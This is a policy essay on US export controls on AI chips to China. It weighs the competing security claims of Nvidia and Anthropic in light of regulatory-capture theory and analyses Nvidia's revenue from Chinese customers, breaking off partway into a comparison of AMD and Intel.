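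More compute lets a country train better models, serve more users and run more experiments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes further than most in expecting these advantages to reinforce one another until other countries find it very hard to catch up (CNAS 2025). A few months earlier, CNAS (2025) had called compute America's "most defensible advantage" despite recent gains in efficiency. CSIS argues that the controls are about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors, which the debate over Huawei tends to obscure. It therefore judges them by the gap in computing power, not by Chinese chipmakers' progress.

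These supporters of denial have no chip or model revenue at stake, which removes one reason to doubt them. But their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached this view independently, because they read the same few estimates of Huawei's output and some of them have worked together.

### Anthropic and the other AI developers

Anthropic's position has hardly changed in two years. It supported the Diffusion Rule that Nvidia attacked, and on April 30, 2025 it sent the Commerce Department proposals for strengthening the rule. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarised the filing's message that keeping the lead in compute through export controls is essential for security and prosperity. The filing itself proposed steps to limit China's access directly and to stop smuggling through other countries. The administration abandoned the rule two weeks after the filing.

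In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that the controls had already limited China's ability to scale up production of advanced chips, though their full effect would take time. He also wanted restrictions on exporting the trained parameters of some models. In July, as the administration was reopening H20 sales, Anthropic welcomed most of the White House's AI Action Plan but insisted that strict controls remained crucial. A year later it asked for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still supported both cooperation with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls".

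OpenAI has a similar business but has been much less consistent. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed keeping China out of the market for American AI altogether and revising the Diffusion Rule so that more countries could buy. Its position on China was close to Anthropic's, but its position on the rest of the world was closer to Nvidia's. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his instinct was that chip controls do not work, since China could build its own factories or find another way around them. He did not ask for sales to resume.

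*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. They were welcoming a slower pace of development, which does not imply support for a ban on chip sales.

Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing as well as AI, and in early 2025 they mostly objected to limits on countries other than China. Microsoft urged the administration to drop the Diffusion Rule's caps for countries such as Switzerland and India, and Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud companies. Semafor contrasted Anthropic's support for stronger controls that March with the stance of Microsoft and Nvidia. But later that year, Microsoft and Anthropic both backed a bill in Congress to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones in the queue for advanced chips. Google and Meta took no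 position on it.

AI developers therefore differ in how much they support denial. Anthropic campaigns for it, while the others either say little or support particular rules that suit them. Most of them would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, so commercial interest alone is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's unusual persistence.

### Substitution, and the risk of a race

Denial may encourage China to do without American chips. Days after R1 appeared, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use compute more efficiently. Anthropic replies that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and that a better method multiplies what a developer can do with the chips it already has. The formula above supports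 the second point as long as methods spread. That support is weaker if Chinese developers find methods that Americans don't, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look harder.

Chinese companies could also replace American chips with Huawei's. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the first controls, so China would have tried to replace American chips anyway. That is true of the government, but a ban also pushes Chinese internet companies to pay for the move away from CUDA. Whether Huawei can supply them depends on the controls on chipmaking equipment, which Amodei requests along with controls on chips.

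In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra gives a more general answer to people who cite Chinese successes by asking where China would be today if it had chips as well as talent and energy. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe that outcome, and a supporter of controls could give the same answer whatever China achieved. The argument needs evidence that a shortage of chips has actually held Chinese developers back.

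The objection about a race concerns how Beijing might respond to falling behind. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. A war over Taiwan would also cut off the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Chinese leaders would fear the same outcome Amodei hopes for, that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony".

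Anthropic regards a close race as the greater danger. It argues that when rivals are close, companies release models before testing them properly and governments delay safety rules for fear of losing ground. It also expects China to engage more seriously on safety when the United States is well ahead. The point about companies is plausible and would apply to Chinese developers as well as American ones, but it leaves out the possibility that the Chinese government might respond to a widening gap with force or sabotage instead of negotiation.

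Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, takes a position between the two. He argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, so Washington should threaten to restrict trade to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Chips are useful for bargaining only if Washington is willing to ease restrictions in return for something, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the restrictions whatever China does.

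How much this matters depends on when the decisive period comes. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, disputes Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will settle the contest, and notes that Amodei set out a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. His window was 2026 to 2027, and Anthropic's paper has since moved it to 2028. A delay of a year or so is small for a forecast of this kind, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it now helps to build its successors.

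The value of denial depends on timing, because China loses compute at once while Huawei needs years to build factories and win over programmers. Amodei writes that China is "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period will very likely fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, Huawei's gains will come too late to matter much. If powerful AI instead spreads through armies and economies over fifteen years, China will have time to build its own supply chain, and the United States will have given up its Chinese customers for an advantage that ended early.

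## The case for discounting both sides: business interest and regulatory capture

Nvidia and Anthropic each profit from the chip policy they defend on security grounds. A sceptic can reply that each company would make its argument whether or not it was true, so neither company's security claims deserve much weight. Each company's critics use this reasoning against it, but hardly anyone applies it to both, even though it works the same way for each. Economists have been developing this reasoning for more than fifty years.

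### How companies profit from regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or firm bends public rules away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was opposing the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

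An industry with political power could ask the government for cash, but new companies would then enter the business to claim a share. Stigler therefore expected it to ask for limits on new competitors instead. It may also want rules about related products. In his example, butter producers want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

A chip export ban helps Anthropic by holding back its Chinese rivals, while Nvidia gains when the government loosens the rules on its chips.

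One of Stigler's examples resembles the chip dispute because it also involved an appeal to security. The United States limited oil imports by quota, officially so that it would have enough domestic oil in a war. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion a year or more. He doubted the official reason because a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, with the Treasury keeping the profits that the quotas gave to the industry.

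The same check casts less doubt on Anthropic's position. A tax on chip exports would raise money, like the 15 percent fee on H20 sales, but the chips would still reach China. If the danger comes from the chips themselves, refusing to sell them is the natural policy, even though it also helps Anthropic. Nvidia's preferred policy fits its stated aim too, because Chinese programmers must use Nvidia's chips to stay with its software. But they could rent those chips in American-owned data centres, where Washington could more easily cut them off later.

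Stigler overstated his conclusion. A ProMarket retrospective, published fifty years after his article, cites his line about industries acquiring regulation as the prime example of his overclaiming. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2022) describes the milder version that the economist Sam Peltzman prefers, in which a rule can do good overall and still favour big companies. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the business. A safety rule may therefore be a good one even if a company profits from it.

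### Principle and profit behind the same rule

Rules that enrich companies often have sincere supporters as well. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, he was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

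Yandle's title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and theirs are the reasons the public hears. Bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the legal sellers are shut. Yandle thought such laws would be hard to repeal as long as the two groups voted together.

Both sides of the chip dispute include some who have a commercial interest and some who don't. Matt Pottinger, Brian Mast and Anthropic all want to withhold chips, but only Anthropic has AI models to sell. On the other side, Nvidia earns revenue from exports, while an official who gains nothing from that revenue may still support exports because he or she believes they spread American influence.

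Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists are separate groups, but a company can be both at once. Amodei may believe that chip controls protect the country and also know that they hurt his competitors. Huang may sincerely fear Huawei's growth and also want the Chinese revenue. Yandle later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It helps explain why certain groups support a rule, but it can't show whether the rule is good. Whether closing bars on Sunday reduces drunkenness doesn't depend on who lobbied for it.

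### What it takes to prove capture

Many people call a rule captured as soon as they find a company that gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. To show capture, they argue, a critic needs:

1. a defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
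3. evidence that the industry acted with the intention of causing the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter's own chapter of the book, explains that policy can also match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public happen to want the same thing.

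A revealing quotation is weak evidence of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law regulating railways, because the new commission would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter. The same caution applies to what Huang or Amodei says about regulators.

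With chips, the first difficulty is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics could look for it in the statutes Congress has passed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. It also treats American leadership in technology as part of national security, and states that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets. Both Anthropic, which supports chip controls, and Nvidia, which opposes them, can therefore cite the Act.

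Critics therefore can't use regulatory capture to settle the security question, because they have to answer it before they can prove capture. Nvidia gained when BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026. Whether that change moved policy away from the public interest depends on whether selling H200s to China makes the United States less secure, which is what the companies disagree about.

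The standard definition of regulatory capture also fits Nvidia more naturally than Anthropic. Export controls regulate chip sellers, so a chip seller that weakened them would be loosening its own regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. Anthropic would be obtaining a restriction on other companies' sales. Their definition can cover that too, because they accept that interests other than the regulated industry sometimes capture a rule.

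Proof of capture does not necessarily mean a rule should be repealed. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. If Anthropic had secured a clause that helped only itself, the rest of the chip controls could still be worth keeping.

### The accusations and the accusers

In May 2025, Anthropic published its proposals on the Diffusion Rule, along with stories of smugglers who hid chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia called the stories "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", a charge similar to regulatory capture (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic answered that national security "is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that smuggling and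 shell companies were a well-documented problem.

Nvidia had its own revenue to protect. Huang had recently told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Diffusion Rule would force the American chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world, as it was already having to do in China.

Neither company really answered the other's point. Customs records can show whether anyone smuggled chips under a false belly, whatever Anthropic's reasons for telling the story. But declaring that security matters more than any company's interest does not show that Anthropic's proposals put security first.

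Many more people accused Anthropic of self-interest in July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, suggested Anthropic was using safety concerns to shield its closed models from competition.

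The letter's supporters also had business interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, said a ban on these models would be "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies that use them, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated such a ban. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also thought it would do nothing about the dangers that worried him most. The Chinese military could use an unpublished model, and anyone likely to misuse an open-weight model for an attack would probably not be a legitimate American business.

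This is a good answer to the accusation about a ban, but it doesn't answer the broader one about competition. Amodei went on to ask for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and both would hold back Moonshot. He may be right that they are needed, but they would still help Anthropic compete.

In August Sacks repeated the charge on the *All-In* podcast, where the investor Gavin Baker also criticised Anthropic. Sacks called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) recounts. These exemptions largely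 address Peltzman's concern about small firms, at least within the United States. They do not help small Chinese developers, which chip controls affect because of where they are headquartered.

Sacks and Baker both invest in technology companies. How much they would gain from lighter regulation depends on what they own, but neither is a neutral judge of a company that competes with so much of the industry.

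Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development acknowledged that calls for regulation get Anthropic "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and it brought further accusations. In a *Global Times* article carried by People's Daily Online, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect Anthropic from their open-source models. Another Chinese specialist, Liu Shaoshan, said that describing AI as a matter of national survival raises barriers to entry and Anthropic's valuation. The *Global Times* is a Communist Party newspaper, and the Chinese government wants the controls removed. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. DeepSeek is one of the companies that the controls are supposed to slow down.

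Some critics have no obvious commercial stake. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Both critics describe a motive, which has no bearing on how many chips Huawei can make.

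Nvidia faced a similar accusation from both parties at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said that Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix's transcript. She added that his friends in the Trump administration also stood to make a lot of money. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, told Huang that "profit will never come before patriotism".

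The senators' interests are political. Warren's accusation also hurts an administration she opposes, and she used the hearing to promise a fight for AI regulation in the next Congress. Party rivalry does not explain Scott's criticism, since a Republican administration had approved the chip sales. But senators of either party can gain by looking tough on China.

Nvidia usually answers that its profits and American security go together, because Huawei will take over any market that American companies leave. The senators were also asking about smuggling, which is a separate matter, because whether a company obeys the export rules doesn't determine whether it is right that they should change.

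### How much a self-interested claim is worth

A motive does not make a claim false. It affects how much anyone can learn from the fact that a company made the claim, and some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose that a listener thinks a security claim is as likely to be true as false. The claim is profitable, so the company would make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. After hearing it, the listener should put the probability that it is true at:

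0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Now suppose that the claim would cost the company money, so that it would make the claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and only 0.1 if it were false. The result is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for Nvidia or Anthropic. In this example, discounting a profitable claim leaves the listener roughly at the starting point of 50 percent, with no reason to go below that and believe the opposite. A sceptic who infers from Nvidia's profits that its chip sales must be dangerous has made a mistake.

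A company's silence can be more informative than a claim that would profit it. With the first set of numbers, silence would lower the probability to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or about 33 percent. Admissions deserve more trust for a similar reason. Amodei said in one sentence that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies and that this was never his goal, and the first statement is easier to accept than the second.

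The 83 percent also depends on the company being well informed. Making a claim against its own interest shows that the company believes the claim. But if the company were as likely to believe the claim when it was false as when it was true, the listener's confidence in it should stay at 50 percent. Anthropic probably knows a great deal about how much compute a frontier model needs, and less about the output of Huawei's factories. Nvidia knows its Chinese customers well, but it has no special knowledge of what the Chinese military would do with more chips.

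These reasons for discounting apply to claims that rest on a company's word. Others can judge checkable evidence directly, though the company chose which evidence to present. Anthropic cites Huawei's low output and Huang cites the number of AI researchers in China, and each has good reason to leave out the other's figure.

People with no chips or models to sell make the same arguments as Nvidia and Anthropic, so discounting both companies also settles less of the debate than it seems to. A government that ignored them would still have to decide whether to approve export licences.

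### Three tests of motive

A company's argument deserves less weight the more closely its position follows its profits. For export controls, the useful measure is China exposure, the revenue or profit a company gains or loses when access to China's market changes.

One test is to compare companies with different exposure to the controls. Stigler made a similar comparison of the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The effect of good roads is a reason not to attribute the limits entirely to business interest,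 since heavy trucks damage poor roads and the public pays for repairs.

Stigler could compare almost fifty states, but there are far fewer large chipmakers and AI developers. Companies also differ in more than their financial exposure to the controls. People who worry about powerful AI may choose to work at Anthropic, so its staff might favour chip controls even if the company earned nothing from them. A match between exposure and opinion would be consistent with self-interest, but it could not show which came first.

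Following one company as its exposure changes avoids part of this problem, because its founders and most of its staff stay the same. If the company changes its security argument soon after its sales in China change, business interest becomes a more likely explanation. But the facts may have changed along with the sales. A ban on an Nvidia chip costs Nvidia revenue and gives Huawei customers, so an honest observer might start to worry more about Huawei at the same time as Nvidia does.

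To test whether a company's position on chip controls reflects conviction, a change in its business also has to affect its interest in those controls. In the summer of 2026, export controls on models forced Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic continued to support chip controls, but this is only weak evidence of conviction because the controls that hurt it covered models.

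The remaining test is whether a company has taken a public position that hurts its own business, which is better evidence of conviction than a position that helps it. OpenAI and Google appeared to do this when they signed the letter defending open-weight models, because cheap open models compete with the closed ones they sell. But signing a letter does a company little harm, and both companies publish some open-weight models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was said to be lobbying against open weights even after it signed.

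A company's position is convincing evidence of its sincerity only if it carried a substantial, foreseeable cost that no other benefit, such as easier recruitment or goodwill in Washington, offset. A lack of such evidence proves little about a company's sincerity, because its beliefs and its profits may never have conflicted.

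## Do chipmakers' positions follow their sales to China?

A chipmaker's current revenue from China is a poor guide to its interest in export controls, because a ban cuts its sales there and raises what it would gain if the ban were lifted. Nvidia argued for access to China when the country supplied a fifth of its revenue, and it still does now that the share is below a tenth. This consistency doesn't show that its security argument is independent of its income. A company's exposure to China depends on how much its sales would change if the rules changed, which outsiders have to estimate.

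### Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar 2025. The annual figures below come from a note in which Nvidia breaks down its revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. The quarterly figures come from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter ending in April 2026 and the report it filed for the following quarter. "China" includes Hong Kong.

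| Period | Total revenue | From customers based in China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | $81.6 billion | $4.55 billion | 6% |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | $96.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 8% |

Most of the fall in Chinese customers' share of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 came from growth elsewhere. If they had spent the same $25 billion as the year before, their share would still have dropped to about 11 percent. Without the controls they would probably have spent more, so this comparison doesn't measure what the controls cost Nvidia.

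In the latest quarter, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers was nearly double that of a year earlier, yet the company shipped hardly any AI chips to China. Its shipments there of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, came to less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion of the revenue from Chinese customers must have come from other sales. Nvidia's business outside data centres, which includes chips for PCs, game consoles, cars and robots, brought in $7.2 billion worldwide, and Chinese customers can't plausibly have bought nearly all of that.

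So a good part of the $7.9 billion was probably data-centre equipment other than Hopper chips. Nvidia does not break the figure down in its filing, but it warns that the final user may be outside China. A server maker such as Lenovo, with headquarters in Hong Kong and Beijing, would probably count as a Chinese customer even if it installed the servers in Ohio. Some of Nvidia's "China" revenue may therefore have little to do with China's access to AI chips.

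### How the method of counting changes the share

Until the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it sent the bill. Using that method, it originally reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China for fiscal 2025, or 13 percent of the total. It now reports $25.0 billion, or 19 percent, for the same year. The original report also attributed $23.7 billion to Singapore, although Nvidia said that customers used Singapore only for invoicing and that it shipped nearly all the products elsewhere. If a Chinese company buys through a Singapore subsidiary, the sale counts as Singapore revenue under the old method and as Chinese revenue under the new one.

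The new method identifies Chinese buyers better, but it misses Chinese users who rent chips. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds servers with Nvidia chips and sells them to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nvidia records the revenue under Taiwan, even though ByteDance's rent helps pay for the chips. If the US government banned the rental, Nvidia might lose the sale.

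A lot of revenue could be hidden this way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a former Biden official who puts this year's AI chip imports by Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at about $80 billion. Yet Nvidia's revenue from customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China was only $2.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Even if other companies made some of those chips, most must be reaching Southeast Asia through server makers and other buyers in the countries that Nvidia lists separately.

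Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Taiwanese customers spent $42.3 billion on all Nvidia products, so the remaining 24 percent was at most about $10 billion, and that includes sales for users in countries such as Japan as well as for Chinese tenants in Malaysia. But the estimate leaves out servers that American companies such as Dell and Super Micro sell abroad.

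According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Parekh also summarises, ByteDance is the main customer for Aolani Cloud's roughly $2.5 billion of hardware in Malaysia, and it reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of DayOne, another data-centre operator. Culper Research estimates that China drove more than 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue last fiscal year. That would be over $43 billion, more than twice the figure for China in Nvidia's accounts.

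Culper is a short seller and profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its estimate deserves the same caution as a company's claim about its own market. "China-driven" is also a loose term. If Chinese tenants rent 40 percent of a data centre, the term could cover all of its chips, 40 percent of them, or only those the operator would not have bought without Chinese customers. The last would be the right measure of exposure, but it is the hardest to obtain.

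Even so, under either the $10 billion ceiling or Culper's estimate, indirect sales could be much larger than Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments. Nvidia's income may now depend more on how BIS handles licences under its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad than on whether Nvidia can ship H200s directly to China.

### The H20 charge and the cost of a lost sale

The clearest cost of the controls in Nvidia's accounts is a $4.5 billion charge. It covers H20 chips that Nvidia could not sell, and commitments to buy more supplies for them, after the government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) was 60.5 percent for the quarter and would have been about 71 percent without the charge. Nvidia still made $18.8 billion in net income that quarter.

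Regaining permission to sell to China earned Nvidia much less than losing it had cost. In late August, Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped anything under them. Those licences eventually produced about $60 million of revenue, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Nvidia (2025) also reported that a single customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s, which allowed the company to reverse $180 million of what it had set aside.

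Unsold H20s were unusually hard to sell outside China, because most customers elsewhere could buy a faster chip. When a chip is in demand everywhere, losing a Chinese sale can cost the chipmaker almost nothing, because it can sell the chip to someone else.

A hypothetical chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make. If Nvidia has spare capacity, it loses $22,500 of profit by turning away a Chinese buyer. If it can't make enough chips for everyone, it loses nothing when an American buyer will pay the same price, and $2,000 when the next buyer offers only $28,000.

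The terms on the H200 make China an even worse customer. Each chip has to enter the United States for inspection, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff on entry. Nvidia has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. If the tariff applied to the full $30,000 price, Nvidia would make $15,000 on a Chinese sale and $22,500 on an American one, so it would earn less by selling to China while supply is short.

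There is good evidence that supply has been short. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia wrote that it had "certain supply constraints" as it moved to its next generation of systems. In November 2025, according to Nvidia, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Strictly, this means that cloud companies had rented out all their chips, but companies in that position tend to order more.

The argument from scarcity works for chips that Nvidia has yet to make, but less well for chips already in stock. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, on H200s in the first half of fiscal 2027, so it evidently could not redirect all of them to customers elsewhere.

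The chip shortage may also end. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and then to $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Having promised to buy that much, Nvidia needs customers for several years. If American demand weakened, China would be the obvious place to find more, so Nvidia has reason to want access before that happens.

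### A market worth nothing in the forecast

Nvidia's forecasts for fiscal 2027 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China. The latest forecast, for the quarter ending in January 2027, is $130 billion in total revenue. Huang still asked for access to the Chinese market, and the company continued to lobby for it.

Huang's estimate of May 2025, that China would be a $50 billion opportunity in 2026, gives an idea of what he hopes for. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, which covers nearly the same months, should come to about $424 billion:

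81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130.0 = 423.6

The third-quarter figure comes from Nvidia, and the fourth-quarter figure is the forecast. Huang's $50 billion estimate of the market is about 12 percent of that total. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, less than the $19.6 billion by which Nvidia's revenue grew between the second quarter and the third. If the market were 50 percent larger than Huang estimated, it would still be less than 18 percent of revenue.

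A $50 billion market matters to any company, even if these percentages make China look dispensable. At a 75 percent gross margin, it would bring Nvidia $37.5 billion of gross profit, or $25 billion if the company had to absorb a 25 percent tariff on all of it. Even at the lower figure, a one-in-fifty chance of opening that market would be worth $500 million a year, far more than lobbying in Washington costs. A forecast covers what a company expects to sell in the next few months, so it can reasonably be zero for a market the company very much wants.

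The hope of future sales is enough to explain the lobbying, but it explains less well why Huang presses so hard. Nvidia has other buyers for its newest chips, and Beijing is blocking many of the sales that Washington has already licensed. Fear of Huawei would help explain his effort. If Huawei became a strong exporter, Nvidia could lose customers in the countries that supply more than 90% of its revenue. That fear might lead Nvidia to accept poor margins in China to limit Huawei's growth.

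Huang describes this same danger as a threat to the United States, but it also gives Nvidia a commercial motive. Positions on chipmaking equipment could help separate the two. Tight equipment controls would hold Huawei back without reducing Nvidia's sales, so a company that feared Huawei might favour them, as might an official worried about American leadership. Huang has put his effort into chip sales instead. He may doubt that equipment controls work, but his emphasis fits the hope of sales somewhat better than it fits fear of Huawei alone.

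Indirect sales give Nvidia a reason to oppose limits on data centres in Southeast Asia, as it did when it attacked the Diffusion Rule, even if it never sells another chip in China itself. But according to Parekh, Nvidia also asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a ceiling that has varied between 30 and 49 percent, which may have reduced its sales. Still, a ceiling of 49 percent leaves plenty of room for ByteDance, and a voluntary limit can also be a way to avoid a stricter one from BIS.

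The remaining possibility is that Huang believes his argument. He told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that if China could not buy American chips it would build its own, so the core of the argument is about two years older than the H20 ban. He has repeated it as Nvidia's Chinese revenue rose and fell. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that Nvidia invented a security argument to win back H20 sales. But Nvidia would have profited from wider access in every one of those years, so the argument never went against its commercial interest.

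Nvidia has at least one financial reason to support export controls, because some of its investments in American AI developers would lose value if Chinese developers used its chips to undercut them. By July 2026 it held $99 billion in equity investments, including stakes in American AI developers. Its gains on equity securities in the first half of the fiscal year were $23.7 billion, compared with $12.4 billion of revenue from Chinese customers. The strength of this incentive is hard to estimate because Nvidia does not report how much of the $99 billion is in AI developers, and those developers also buy its chips. The incentive has not visibly softened Nvidia's position.

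Nvidia also makes this argument as a company, not just through Huang. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and that the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. In the *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared around then, an Nvidia representative made the familiar case that America's AI infrastructure has to win worldwide. Huang's absence was too short to show whether another chief executive would have pressed as hard for China sales.

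In his Senate statement, Huang wrote that he had been devoted to building the business and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He was explaining why the company had failed to anticipate how China might obtain restricted technology. But by then he had been making geopolitical claims in support of chip sales for years. The admission suggests that he knew the market much better than he knew the security problem. That bears on how much weight his security views should get, though it doesn't make him insincere.

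### What investors thought controls would cost

Share prices offer a way to measure the business interest of many suppliers at once. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses supply-chain data to find the American companies that sold to Chinese companies placed under US export controls. It then compares those suppliers' share returns around the dates the controls were imposed with the returns predicted from the wider market's movements.

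The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing declined. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

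So investors thought that controls would hurt sellers, which supports the assumption behind the suspicion of Nvidia. But the study is limited evidence about Nvidia today. It deals mainly with controls on named Chinese customers, while the chip rules since October 2022 cover the whole country. The suppliers it covers often had no other buyers waiting, whereas Nvidia in 2026 has had them. Other news about trade with China may also have moved share prices on the same days. The $130 billion fall in suppliers' market value is a private loss, so it does not measure what the country lost or whether the added security was worth it.

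### AMD and Intel

Nvidia is more outspoken than its share of revenue from China would lead one to expect. The shares below come from annual reports, except for Nvidia's, and are only roughly comparable because the years and counting methods differ. Equipment makers, for example, count machines they deliver to factories in China, including factories that Korean and Taiwanese companies own.

| Company | China's share of revenue | Where its interest mainly lies |
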